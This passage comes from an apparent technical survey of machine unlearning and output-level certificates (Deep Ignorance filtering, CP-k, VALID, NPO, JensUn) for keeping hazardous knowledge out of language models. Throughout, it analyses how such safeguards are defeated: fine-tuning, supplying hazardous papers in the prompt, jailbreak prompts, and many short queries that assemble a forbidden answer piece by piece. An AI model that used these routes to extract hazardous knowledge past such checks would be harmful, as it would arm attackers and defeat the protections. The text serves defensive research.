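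Conversely, two distributions can be identical even though individual models drawn from them are far apart, as happens when a developer retrains twice with different random seeds. This weakens another piece of evidence from Alkhatib and colleagues. They compare the saliency maps of a retrained model and a model produced by a certified unlearning method. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier. The two models' maps differ visibly, but the maps of two retrained models might too, so comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show that the distributions differ.

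A narrower version of their claim still holds. A certificate limits harmful output only relative to a retrained model, so it guarantees little if k is large or if retrained models are themselves harmful.

### Whether a hazard-free model is safe

Alkhatib and colleagues give several examples of retrained models that can still do some of what they were meant to forget. An image generator trained on openly licensed pictures still produced recognisable images of SpongeBob SquarePants. Retraining an ImageNet classifier without certain images lowered its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. But when the classifier could name a set of labels, large enough to include the right one about 95% of the time, its miss rate on the forgotten images rose only from 6% to 8%.

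A model can also combine what it learned from permitted data with facts in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of similar people. A user who supplies the person's address and demographic details might still get a correct guess about that person's health. Similarly, a chemist could supply half of a synthesis route and ask the model for the rest.

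*Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct evidence about hazardous knowledge, because its researchers trained models from scratch on filtered data. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialised text. The researchers had a language model extract key terms for the filter from the WMDP forget set for biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final one. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 4.96% there. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, even when the classifier reviewed documents in both stages.

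| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

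The first set of biology questions excludes those that models could guess from the options alone, and the second excludes those that make sense only when all the options are shown. When the researchers scored each option separately, so that the models couldn't compare them, the filtered models did about as well as chance. When the options were shown together, the same models scored about ten percentage points above chance. That margin may reflect leftover knowledge or general skill at multiple-choice tests.

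The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing material as models that had received protective training only after pretraining. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models on hazard-related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. An unlearned model with a certificate would share this kind of resistance, because fine-tuning is a form of post-processing. The researchers caution that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, and they expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data.

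Filtering gave no protection when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text, made them much worse at using the abstract. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every defence in the study.

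Closeness to R can therefore be useless on such prompts, or even harmful. Suppose R extracts hazardous instructions from a supplied paper 80% of the time. With k = 0.1, a limit on increases allows the updated model to do so up to 88% of the time. It also keeps the rate at about 78% or more, because the probability of a harmless response can rise only from 20% to about 22%. Effective circuit breaking would violate even a limit on increases alone, such as near access-freeness, the condition Vyas and colleagues use for copyright. The developer is free to make the model safer than R only if the limit on increases applies just to harmful responses.

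For some hazards, filtering may not produce a safe R. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts its results with those of two studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. In those studies, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. The paper suggests the results differ because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge.

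None of this gives a value for R(H). The models had no instruction training, and the researchers measured knowledge with questions that are only a proxy for dangerous ability. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, so their failure to answer is little evidence that a far more capable model trained on the same filtered text couldn't work out the missing facts from ordinary biology.

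### Differences on benign tasks

Removing over 8% of the training documents could easily affect harmless abilities, and the researchers warn that standard benchmarks may miss some effects. The strict filter lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. With the milder final stage, LAMBADA accuracy rose by 7 points, possibly because of the documents that replaced the discarded ones or chance differences between training runs.

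A developer who requires closeness to R on every prompt accepts all such differences, good and bad. If the original model P correctly explains how an antidote works in 60% of its responses and R does so in 20%, then k₁ + k₂ must be at least ln 3 ≈ 1.1 on that question. The developer can avoid this by using P as the reference on benign prompts and R on hazardous ones, provided they can tell the two apart.

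More than one model can serve as the hazard-free reference. The two filtered models in the table were both trained on data without the flagged material, yet their scores on LAMBADA, a test unrelated to biology, differ by almost 7 points. A guarantee of closeness to R therefore means little until the developer has specified which documents R's training leaves out and what replaces them.

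## Enforcing closeness to a hazard-free model during generation

Training a model towards a hazard-free reference doesn't guarantee that the finished model stays close to it. A developer can enforce closeness during generation by checking each draft response and discarding any that is much more likely under the model than under the reference. This limits how much more likely a response can be than under the reference, but not how much less likely, so the system can still suppress a response completely.

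### Near access-freeness and CP-k

Near access-freeness, the copyright condition of Vyas and colleagues, is a limit of this kind. If R_C is the safe model trained without access to a protected work C, then for every prompt x and every such work, the served model Q must satisfy

D∞(Q(·|x)‖R_C(·|x)) ≤ k.

The same factor of e^k applies to any set of responses. If the safe model would reproduce a poem once in 10³⁰ responses, Q can do so at most about 22,000 times in 10³⁰ when k is 10.

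The safe model, R_C, receives the same prompt as Q, so keeping Q close to it does not prevent Q from repeating text in the prompt. If the prompt contains the poem and asks the model to print it, R_C will do so, and Q may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable for copyright because the user supplied the text. For hazardous knowledge it is a weakness, and *Deep Ignorance* found the same one in filtered models, which could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

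Training a separate safe model for each protected work would take too much compute. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the training data into two shards and train one model on each. If a work appears in only one shard, the model trained on the other shard is safe for that work. To illustrate this, they added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a set of small images. An image generator trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, while each shard model reproduced only the picture in its own shard.

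A served model then has to stay close to both shard models, q₁ and q₂. One way is to make each response's probability proportional to the smaller of its probabilities under q₁ and q₂. As in the previous section, the required k is at most −ln(overlap), where the overlap is the sum of these smaller probabilities over all responses. Suppose each shard model outputs a different memorised poem half the time, and both otherwise sample from the same distribution. The overlap is 0.5, so k is 0.69, and the combined model never outputs either poem.

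For long text, it is infeasible to compute the smaller of the two shard models' probabilities for every possible response. CP-k avoids this by comparing probabilities only for the responses it samples. It draws a response y from any model P, even one trained on all the data, and accepts it if ln(P(y|x)/q(y|x)) ≤ k for both shard models q. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until a response passes.

Redrawing until a draft is accepted weakens the limit. If the procedure accepts a draft on a given prompt with probability ν, an acceptable response has a final probability of P(y|x)/ν, so the limit rises from k to k + ln(1/ν). Setting k to the median log-ratio makes ν one half and adds 0.69 nats. On a prompt where only one draft in a million passes, which an attacker can look for, the addition is 13.8 nats and the system needs a million drafts on average.

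Random shards don't help much with hazardous knowledge. If 10,000 documents discuss nerve agents, each shard receives about 5,000 of them, and both models may learn the same synthesis route. Combining the models keeps whatever both have learned. Vyas and colleagues mention other ways to obtain a safe model, such as grouping related works before splitting the data, using only text written before the protected work, or training on a small, carefully checked dataset. For hazardous knowledge, the last option amounts to training a hazard-free model on filtered data.

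*Anchored Decoding* avoids discarding whole drafts by limiting the KL divergence at each token, but this gives weaker control over rare outputs.

### How VALID accepts or rejects a draft

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) adapts CP-k for systems that should discuss only one subject. Its example is a health chatbot that a user tries to trick into helping with tax fraud. The procedure, VALID, combines a capable general model, P, with a much smaller guide model, G, trained only on permitted text. For each prompt x, VALID works as follows.

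1. Sample a complete response y from P, and let N be its length in tokens.
2. Compute ln(P(y|x)/G(y)). The guide doesn't receive the prompt, so G(y) is the probability it gives to the response alone.
3. If the result is at most kN, return the response.
4. Otherwise discard the response and try again. After T failures, return "Abstained".

The served system Q then satisfies

Q(y|x) ≤ T · e^(kN) · G(y)

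for every response y and every prompt x. (Emde and colleagues also use base-2 logarithms and write the bound as 2^(kN)·T·G(y).)

On any attempt, the system returns y only if it has rejected all earlier drafts, P produces y, and y passes the check. The check is deterministic for a given prompt and response. If y fails, its probability under Q is zero and the bound holds trivially. If y passes, then P(y|x) ≤ e^(kN) · G(y), so each attempt returns y with probability at most e^(kN) · G(y). Adding these probabilities over at most T attempts gives the bound.

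Unlike CP-k, VALID stops after T attempts. This matters because CP-k's bound has an extra term that can become very large on prompts where the procedure rejects almost every output. In VALID, allowing ten attempts instead of one loosens the bound by a factor of ten on every prompt.

### Why the bound holds for every prompt

The right-hand side of the bound doesn't contain the prompt x. A jailbreak can change P(y|x), but not the length of y or the probability that the guide assigns to y.

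Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the response "The cow drinks milk". Telling the model to repeat the sentence makes that response very likely, which raises the log-ratio and can lead the system to reject it. A vaguer prompt, such as asking which animal drinks milk, makes the response less likely, so the system can accept it. To extract a forbidden response, an attacker therefore needs a prompt that makes the response as likely as possible without exceeding the threshold. Such a prompt is difficult to find without access to the guide, and even the best one cannot raise the chance of getting the response above the bound.

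The proof also assumes nothing about P, so it would hold even if someone had fine-tuned P on weapons manuals. But the check must use the same probabilities the system samples from. If a developer samples at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, but computes the log-ratio at a temperature of 1, the guarantee no longer holds.

Because the guide ignores the prompt, pasting a hazardous paper into the prompt doesn't loosen the bound, although it would under near access-freeness. The drawback is that the guide gives low probability to anything specific to the user's question. Suppose a medical answer repeats a rare six-token drug name from the prompt. The general model predicts each token almost with certainty because the name is in the prompt, while the guide gives each a probability of 0.0001. The name alone adds about 55 nats to the log-ratio, out of a total allowance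 of 150 nats for a 50-token answer with k = 3.

### Why the threshold depends on length

Log-ratios add up over tokens, so they grow with the length of a response. In an example by Emde and colleagues, the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in permitted text and 0.01 in forbidden text. For a response of N tokens, the log-ratio is then N ln 2 if the text is permitted and N ln 10 if it is forbidden.

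With a fixed threshold of 20 nats, the system would accept forbidden responses of up to eight tokens and reject permitted ones longer than 28. A threshold of 1.5 nats per token separates the two kinds at any length.

The factor e^(kN) grows with the response's length in tokens, N, but G(y) usually shrinks. If g is the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities, the bound equals T · e^(N(k + ln g)). For a given g, the bound gets tighter as responses get longer if k is below −ln g, and looser if k is above it. For g = 0.01, this threshold is about 4.6 nats per token.

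### A worked certificate

Suppose a forbidden response has 50 tokens, the guide gives them an average probability of 0.01, and the developer sets k = 3 and T = 5. The guide's probability for the whole response is 0.01⁵⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and e^150 is about 10⁶⁵. The bound is therefore

5 × e^150 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻³⁵.

No prompt can make the system return this exact text with a higher probability.

But this bound covers only one wording. To bound the probability of the harmful set H, we add up the bounds for every response in it. Suppose a writer could fill each of the 50 positions with any of four interchangeable words, and the guide gives every version the same probability. There are 4⁵⁰ versions, and their bounds add up to about 0.00009. With five words per position, the sum exceeds 6, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

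The sum has a simpler form if no response in H is longer than N tokens:

Q(H|x) ≤ T · e^(kN) · G(H).

With the same k, T and N, the guide's total probability of harmful output must be at most about 10⁻⁷⁰ to guarantee a harmful-output probability of 0.0001. Sampling from the guide could not confirm a probability that small. Near access-freeness avoids this problem because its factor, e^k, doesn't grow with length. But a fixed k would make CP-k reject most long answers, since the log-ratios between separately trained models tend to grow with length.

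Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable because the forbidden set is exponentially large and hard to describe. They instead use the largest bound for any single forbidden response, which they call a domain certificate. In practice, they calculate it over a finite test set of forbidden responses.

A certificate of about 10⁻⁹ has been recommended for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from the forbidden test set per year. The certificate limits the probability of each response in the test set separately. At about 315 million requests a year, a single forbidden response with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear less than once a year on average. But if the test set contained 10,000 such responses, the certificate would allow about 3,150 of them a year. It would also place no limit on paraphrases outside the test set.

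### The experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. They trained every guide from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model.

| Permitted domain | General model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 33.7 million | Film reviews, a text-inference benchmark, the Bible |
| Computer-science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109.3 million | Newsgroup posts on other subjects, plus the texts above |
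| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | Non-medical questions and answers |

When k was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted responses, 95% of the forbidden responses in each of the three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

These numbers are so small partly because any particular long text is improbable, even without protection. A more informative measure is the general model's probability of producing a forbidden response to the ordinary prompt, divided by VALID's bound. In the medical domain, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99% of the ratios exceeded 10⁶. These ratios understate the benefit, because an attacker could make the unprotected model much more likely to produce the response than it is with the ordinary prompt.

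Those forbidden responses came from existing datasets. The results varied much more for forbidden responses that the general model wrote itself. With 10% of permitted responses rejected, the median ratio was about 10³³, but for a tenth of the forbidden responses it was 10⁻⁸ or lower. For these, the bound was at least 100 million times larger than the response's ordinary probability, so it guaranteed very little. Rejecting 20% of permitted responses raised the ratio's 10th percentile to about 10³.

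The check also classified responses well. On the medical datasets, the best threshold, 5.35 per token, rejected 99% of forbidden responses and only 1% of permitted ones. If this is in the theorem's base-2 units, it lets each token be about 41 times as likely under the general model as under the guide, on average. This is much looser than the closeness described in earlier sections, but the check still works because forbidden text is so improbable under the guide.

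Stricter certificates required more rejections. To certify every forbidden response in the medical test set at 10⁻⁵ with one attempt, the system had to reject 15% of permitted responses. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rate of wrongful rejections for k above 2 and loosened the bound only fivefold.

To measure how much the check reduced accuracy, the researchers counted a benchmark question as answered correctly only if the general model chose the right option and the check accepted the reference answer.

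| Certificate | PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) | Medical and related questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | not given |
| 1 | not given | 37.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% | not given |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% | 14.1% |

Even at the threshold corresponding to a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, the score on the MMLU questions was only 37.1%. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and it gave many correct MMLU answers probabilities as low as those of non-medical text. The method can thus reject useful answers on a permitted subject simply because they are unlike the guide's training data. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on questions like those in MMLU would help.

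The guide could not replace the general model. In a toy number-sorting task, a model trained like the guide but on complete sequences produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. In the medical domain, a very small guide, with 27 million parameters, gave clearly weaker certificates than guides with 60 million or 184 million.

### What a guide cannot judge

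Checking a response without its prompt can miss harmful advice. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year." That is a good answer to how often a tax report is due but terrible advice on how often to shower, and G(y) is the same for both. Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

A small guide may also give similar probabilities to sentences with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can stop a model from discussing a subject but probably can't align its behaviour within one. This is a serious limitation for hazardous knowledge, because a guide trained on medical text that includes toxicology may assign about the same probability to a warning against mixing two substances as to an instruction to mix them. The forbidden questions in the medical experiment were deliberately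 non-medical, and none of the experiments tested weapons knowledge.

The method works best when the permitted subject is narrow and far from the hazard. A general assistant would need a guide trained on every permitted subject, which is close to training a full hazard-free model. This guide would predict ordinary answers better, so the developer could use a smaller k. But its training would also cover more chemistry, which could raise the probability it assigns to harmful text and loosen the bound. Emde and colleagues leave larger specialised guides to future work.

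VALID also leaves the general model's weights unchanged, so its bound holds only when a service runs the check on every response. Anyone who obtains the weights can sample from P directly, without the bound. The method therefore does not protect openly released models.

### How near access-free models can still copy

The original copyright guarantee is weaker than it looks. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that combining two shard models by taking the smaller of their probabilities can produce a model that recites a protected work word for word, even when the prompt only describes the work's ideas and contains none of its wording.

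The proof uses a deliberately bad training algorithm that stores each work under a description of its ideas and outputs the work when a prompt matches that description. Suppose only one work matches the prompt. The model trained on the shard containing that work outputs it with probability 1. The other model has nothing stored under the description, so it falls back on an ordinary language model, which gives the work a tiny probability, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The first model gives every other response probability zero, so only the work has a positive probability under both models. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one therefore raises the work's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1.

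This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, whose limit depends on the prompt. Here the overlap is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so k is about 230 nats, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful. The same could happen with a synthesis route that only one shard contains. A developer who reports a small k for typical prompts has therefore not shown that k is small for hazardous ones. Cohen notes that CP-k would sometimes run forever on this construction, whereas VALID would abstain after reaching its limit on attempts.

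Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators protected by a variant of CP-k. When the prompt was a picture's original caption, a single generated image infringed the picture's copyright 0.40% of the time. Generating many images and keeping the one most like the original raised this to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the same method raised the rate from 8.52% to 77.36%. The variant fixed the share of drafts to accept instead of fixing k, so the CP-k theorem doesn't directly apply. Someone looking for instructions they don't know would also have no original to compare against, and would need another way to recognise a correct answer.

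A second theorem by Cohen shows that a model can satisfy a small, fixed k on every prompt and still reveal its training data over many queries. The safe model in this proof only flips fair coins, so it contains no information about any work. The served model answers prompt number j with a single binary digit, slightly biased towards the jth digit of its training data. With k = 0.1, it can give the correct digit up to 55.3% of the time. A user who repeats a prompt about 2,500 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly recover that digit. Recovering a text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits each, takes about 20 million queries. With k = 11.1 nats, or 16 bits, the model can give 16 correct digits at a time, so 500 queries are enough.

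Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, but the theorem shows that a limit on each response doesn't limit what a user can assemble from many. The obvious way to extract hazardous knowledge is to ask for one reagent or temperature at a time, and VALID's bound is weak for such short answers. With the settings of the worked certificate, the bound on the probability of producing a given five-token answer is 0.0016, compared with 7 × 10⁻³⁵ for a 50-token answer. Someone who asked 1,000 times could therefore have up to about an 80% chance of getting the five-token answer at least once. In their medical experiments, Emde and colleagues focused on responses of at least ten tokens.

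Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which covers everything a user produces after any number of prompts. A user who would rarely reproduce a protected work with a model trained without it must also rarely reproduce it with the real model. This comparison suits hazardous knowledge well, because it measures what access to the real model adds to an attacker's abilities. Cohen proves that differentially private training provides the guarantee, but only if at most one training example derives from each protected work, a condition that isn't met by a synthesis route that appears in hundreds of documents.

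## Measured divergence in unlearned language models

Developers who unlearn hazardous knowledge usually fine-tune the model's weights and enforce no limit on divergence afterwards. If the unlearning works, the divergence from the original model on hazardous prompts must be at least the minimum needed to cut the probability of harmful output from p to ε, while on other prompts it can stay close to zero. The evidence on whether trained models follow this pattern is patchy because many studies measure benchmark accuracy or a judge's score instead of the probability of harmful output, and few measure divergence on the same prompts.

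### How fast a model moves away from the original

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the forget-set answers, and it pushes just as hard on an answer that is already very unlikely as on one that is still common. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as an answer becomes rarer. For a forget-set answer y to a prompt x, let r = Q(y|x)/P(y|x). *Negative Preference Optimization* defines the loss as the average over the forget set of

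(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. The gradient for each answer is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

This weight is 1 at the start, when r = 1. Once an answer has become 100 times less likely, the weight is 0.02 for β = 1 and 0.77 for β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, which has no lower bound, the NPO loss cannot fall below zero.

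The paper proves that, in logistic regression, the weights move away from their starting values more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent, assuming nearly perpendicular inputs and no more forget examples than input dimensions. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Ignoring constants, going from 100 to 10,000 steps multiplies the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and only doubles it under NPO. The theorem doesn't show that the weights stop moving away under NPO, and it doesn't cover language models.

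For language models, the evidence comes from TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. The researchers made Llama-2-7B-chat forget 10% of the authors and tracked its divergence from the original model on the forget set. They measured this as KL(Q‖P), where Q is the updated model and P is the original. The divergence became very large under gradient ascent but stayed moderate under NPO, where it eventually levelled off. NPO combined with training on retained data was the only method that forgot meaningfully while keeping most of the model's utility. The researchers concluded that unlearning methods should not try to maximise this divergence.

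That conclusion depends partly on how TOFU scores forgetting. The score is a p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, and it counts as meaningful forgetting. The retrained model writes fluent answers with the wrong details, so a model that produces gibberish scores poorly even though it reveals nothing about the forgotten authors. The experiment therefore shows that moderately diverged models resembled the retrained model, but not that moderate divergence minimizes the probability of harmful output.

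Resemblance to the retrained model also explains why raising the weight of the retained data from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility. Forgetting got worse only at higher weights. The researchers suggest that retained data preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used a simple classifier with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples. The researchers measured KL(R‖Q), the divergence from the retrained model to the unlearned one, on both forget and retain data. When the forget and retain inputs came from well-separated distributions, gradient ascent and NPO both brought this divergence below 0.005 on the forget data. On the retain data, it kept growing under gradient ascent but stabilised when the researchers combined NPO with a retain loss. When the forget and retain inputs came from the same distribution, the two divergences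 were necessarily equal, so no method could lower one by raising the other.

### Training towards a chosen target

NPO specifies what the model should stop doing but not what it should do instead. In *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025) construct a target distribution, T, for each token. They first train a copy of the original model further on the forget set and note which tokens' logits rise. To form T, they subtract a multiple of each rise from the corresponding original logit and leave the other logits unchanged. Their method, RKLU, then trains the model to minimise KL(Q‖T) at each token of the forget set.

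Suppose the original model completes a sentence about an author's birthplace with "Karachi" 60% of the time, and with "Lahore" and "Islamabad" 20% each. If the extra training raises only the logit of "Karachi", and the method subtracts 5 from that logit, the target distribution gives "Karachi" 1% and the other two 49.5% each. This applies the two-factor update to one token and has the same weakness, because an alternative spelling of "Karachi" whose logit did not rise would gain probability along with the wrong cities.

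The order of the models matters at the start of training, when Q still equals P.

| Subtracted from the logit of "Karachi" | KL(Q‖T) | KL(T‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5.08 | 0.92 |

The first column keeps growing as the target makes the answer less likely, while the second barely changes. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that KL(Q‖T) concentrates training on tokens the model should stop producing. They also report that it worked better than the opposite order, KL(T‖Q), in their experiments. A small loss at the end of training means that the model is close to T and has therefore moved away from the original.

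On TOFU, RKLU achieved a forgetting score above 0.05 for 10% of the authors without using retained data. The target distribution performed poorly when the researchers used it directly as a model, especially on reworded questions. RKLU lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks such as PIQA and HellaSwag from 58.27% to 57.30%, while NPO lowered it to 55.73% and gradient ascent to 53.59%. These accuracy figures don't measure how much the model's responses to ordinary prompts changed.

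*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed refusal as the target, "No idea" repeated to the length of the original answer. Its method, JensUn, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in both directions and cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per token. On the forget set, this is the divergence between the model's prediction and a distribution that puts all its probability on the target's next token. On the retain set, it is the divergence between the updated and original models' predictions.

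Their argument for this choice is about the first steps of training. If the model assigns probability q to the required refusal token, the total size of the gradient with respect to the logits is 2(1 − q) for the KL divergence from the refusal to the model, and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Probability of the refusal token, q | KL gradient | Jensen–Shannon gradient |
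|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.00 | 0.000014 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At the start of training, the updated model is identical to the original, so the retain loss has zero gradient and cannot oppose the forget loss. With KL divergence, the forget loss's gradient is already near full strength at this point, and it damages the model before the retain loss can counteract it. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the two gradients stayed similar in size throughout training. Starting with both gradients near zero might have stalled the unlearning, but it didn't in the experiments.

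A model trained with a bounded loss can still diverge far from the original. If the original model P answers a question with "No idea" once in a million responses and the updated model Q always does, KL(Q‖P) is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, whichever loss produced the change. JensUn is therefore a method for making a model diverge far from the original on the forget set while changing its other behaviour as little as possible.

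Singh and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars. They asked each question in 15 wordings, with and without other answered questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as forgotten only if a judge model marked every answer wrong. The win rate in the table compares the quality of the unlearned and original models' responses to general instructions, and 0.5 means equal quality.

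| Method | Facts still recoverable | Accuracy on retained facts | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 0.00 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| KL divergence | 1.0% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

The models unlearned with NPO and JensUn have almost the same MMLU score, although one writes much worse responses than the other. MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model can still pick an option after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph.

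The first column is stricter than an average harmful-output probability because a single correct answer counts against the method. But it cannot detect very low rates. JensUn's result amounts to no correct answers out of about 3,000. If those answers were independent, the average rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But many are answers to versions of the same question, so they support only a weaker bound.

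JensUn performed worse on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. After unlearning ten people with JensUn, Phi-3 Mini still produced 6.1% of the facts in response to direct questions and 16.3% in fill-in-the-blank questions, down from 78.6% and 91.0%. With NPO, the figures were 50.4% and 55.4%. JensUn also reduced accuracy on direct questions about knowledge the developer wanted to keep, from 60.8% to 42.4%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 63.2%, so here too the general benchmark barely reflected a large loss.

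### Whether suppression survives further training

In the historical-facts test, KL divergence and JensUn seem to suppress facts about equally well. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on unrelated data, and the share of recoverable facts rose from 1% to 40% with KL divergence but only from 0% to 3% with JensUn. Fine-tuning on the retained historical facts raised the share to 51% with KL divergence and 23% with JensUn. Doubling the number of unlearning steps reduced JensUn's 23% to 3% but left the KL-divergence model's share at 51%. Both models had learned to avoid the answers, so a large divergence on the forget set would probably not have shown which model's suppression would last.

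Attackers might also have some of the forgotten material. When the researchers fine-tuned the JensUn model on the forgotten questions for two of the five historical topics, the share of facts that could be recovered on the other three reached 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. The tests covered facts about fishing disputes and witch trials in models of a few billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how a larger model would retain a synthesis route.

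Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied whether allowing more divergence during safety training makes its effects last longer. They trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Two automated judges scored the safety of responses to the harmful prompts, and a reward model scored helpfulness on the rest. For each prompt, their method maximises

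−λ ln(average of e^(−reward/λ)) − β · KL(Q‖P),

where the average is over the model's responses, λ controls how heavily bad responses count, and β sets the price of leaving the original model.

The first term gives consistent models a higher score. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, and another earns 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training scores both at 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.9 but the second scores only 0.45. This penalty makes sense because later fine-tuning can make existing bad responses more common with little divergence. The researchers derive the term from the lowest average reward that any later model could have if its average KL divergence from the safety-trained model stays within a budget.

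Sabbaghi and colleagues then lowered β in safety training, which let the model move further from the original, and fine-tuned the resulting models on another task. Models with a larger KL allowance kept a higher safety reward. The researchers explain that a tight limit leaves too little room to find a consistently safe model. But they compared only allowances that preserved helpfulness and the variety of the model's responses, so the experiment doesn't show that more divergence is always better. It also tested safety training rather than unlearning, and measured a judge's reward rather than the probability of harmful output.

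The main experiments kept the safety-trained models' divergence from the original model near 0.1 nats per token. This adds up to about 20 nats over a 200-token response, far more than the minimum needed to remove a 20% risk. At similar divergences, models trained with the new objective kept their refusals better than models trained to maximise the average reward, so the size of the divergence did not determine how long the refusals lasted.

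During the later fine-tuning, by contrast, models that diverged further from their safety-trained versions lost more safety. Across 48 combinations of data and settings for Mistral, most divergences fell between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3. A developer could use this range to decide which fine-tuning to prepare for, but it describes ordinary training, and an attacker who doesn't care about helpfulness can exceed it.

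### Predicting damage from divergence on the new task

If unlearning requires a large change on the forget set, a developer will want to predict the damage elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a predictor that needs no data from the other tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. Forgetting increased with KL(P‖Q) on the new task. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation, and the researchers attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. The size of the change in the weights did not consistently predict forgetting.

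The researchers found a closer relationship in a small image classifier trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They measured how much the classifier forgot about pictures of clothing. The same curve fitted the results from both training methods and explained 96% of the variation.

This experiment also gives causal evidence. Because many label distributions were equally correct, the researchers could compute the one closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels. Choosing a solution with less divergence therefore reduced forgetting in this classifier. For language models, the evidence is mostly correlational, although in a related check, a model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned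 model forgot about as little as the reinforcement-learned model did.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not study unlearning, and it is unclear which direction of KL divergence to use when applying their result to it. We can treat harmless answers to hazardous prompts as the new task. Cutting the probability of harmful output from 0.2 to 0.0001 then requires a KL(P‖Q) of 1.34 nats with the update that diverges least, and 1.52 nats with one that substitutes a stock refusal the original model very rarely gave. If KL(P‖Q) is the right predictor, the two updates should cause similar damage elsewhere. But KL(Q‖P) is 0.22 nats for the first and 2.44 for the second, which would suggest a large difference in damage.

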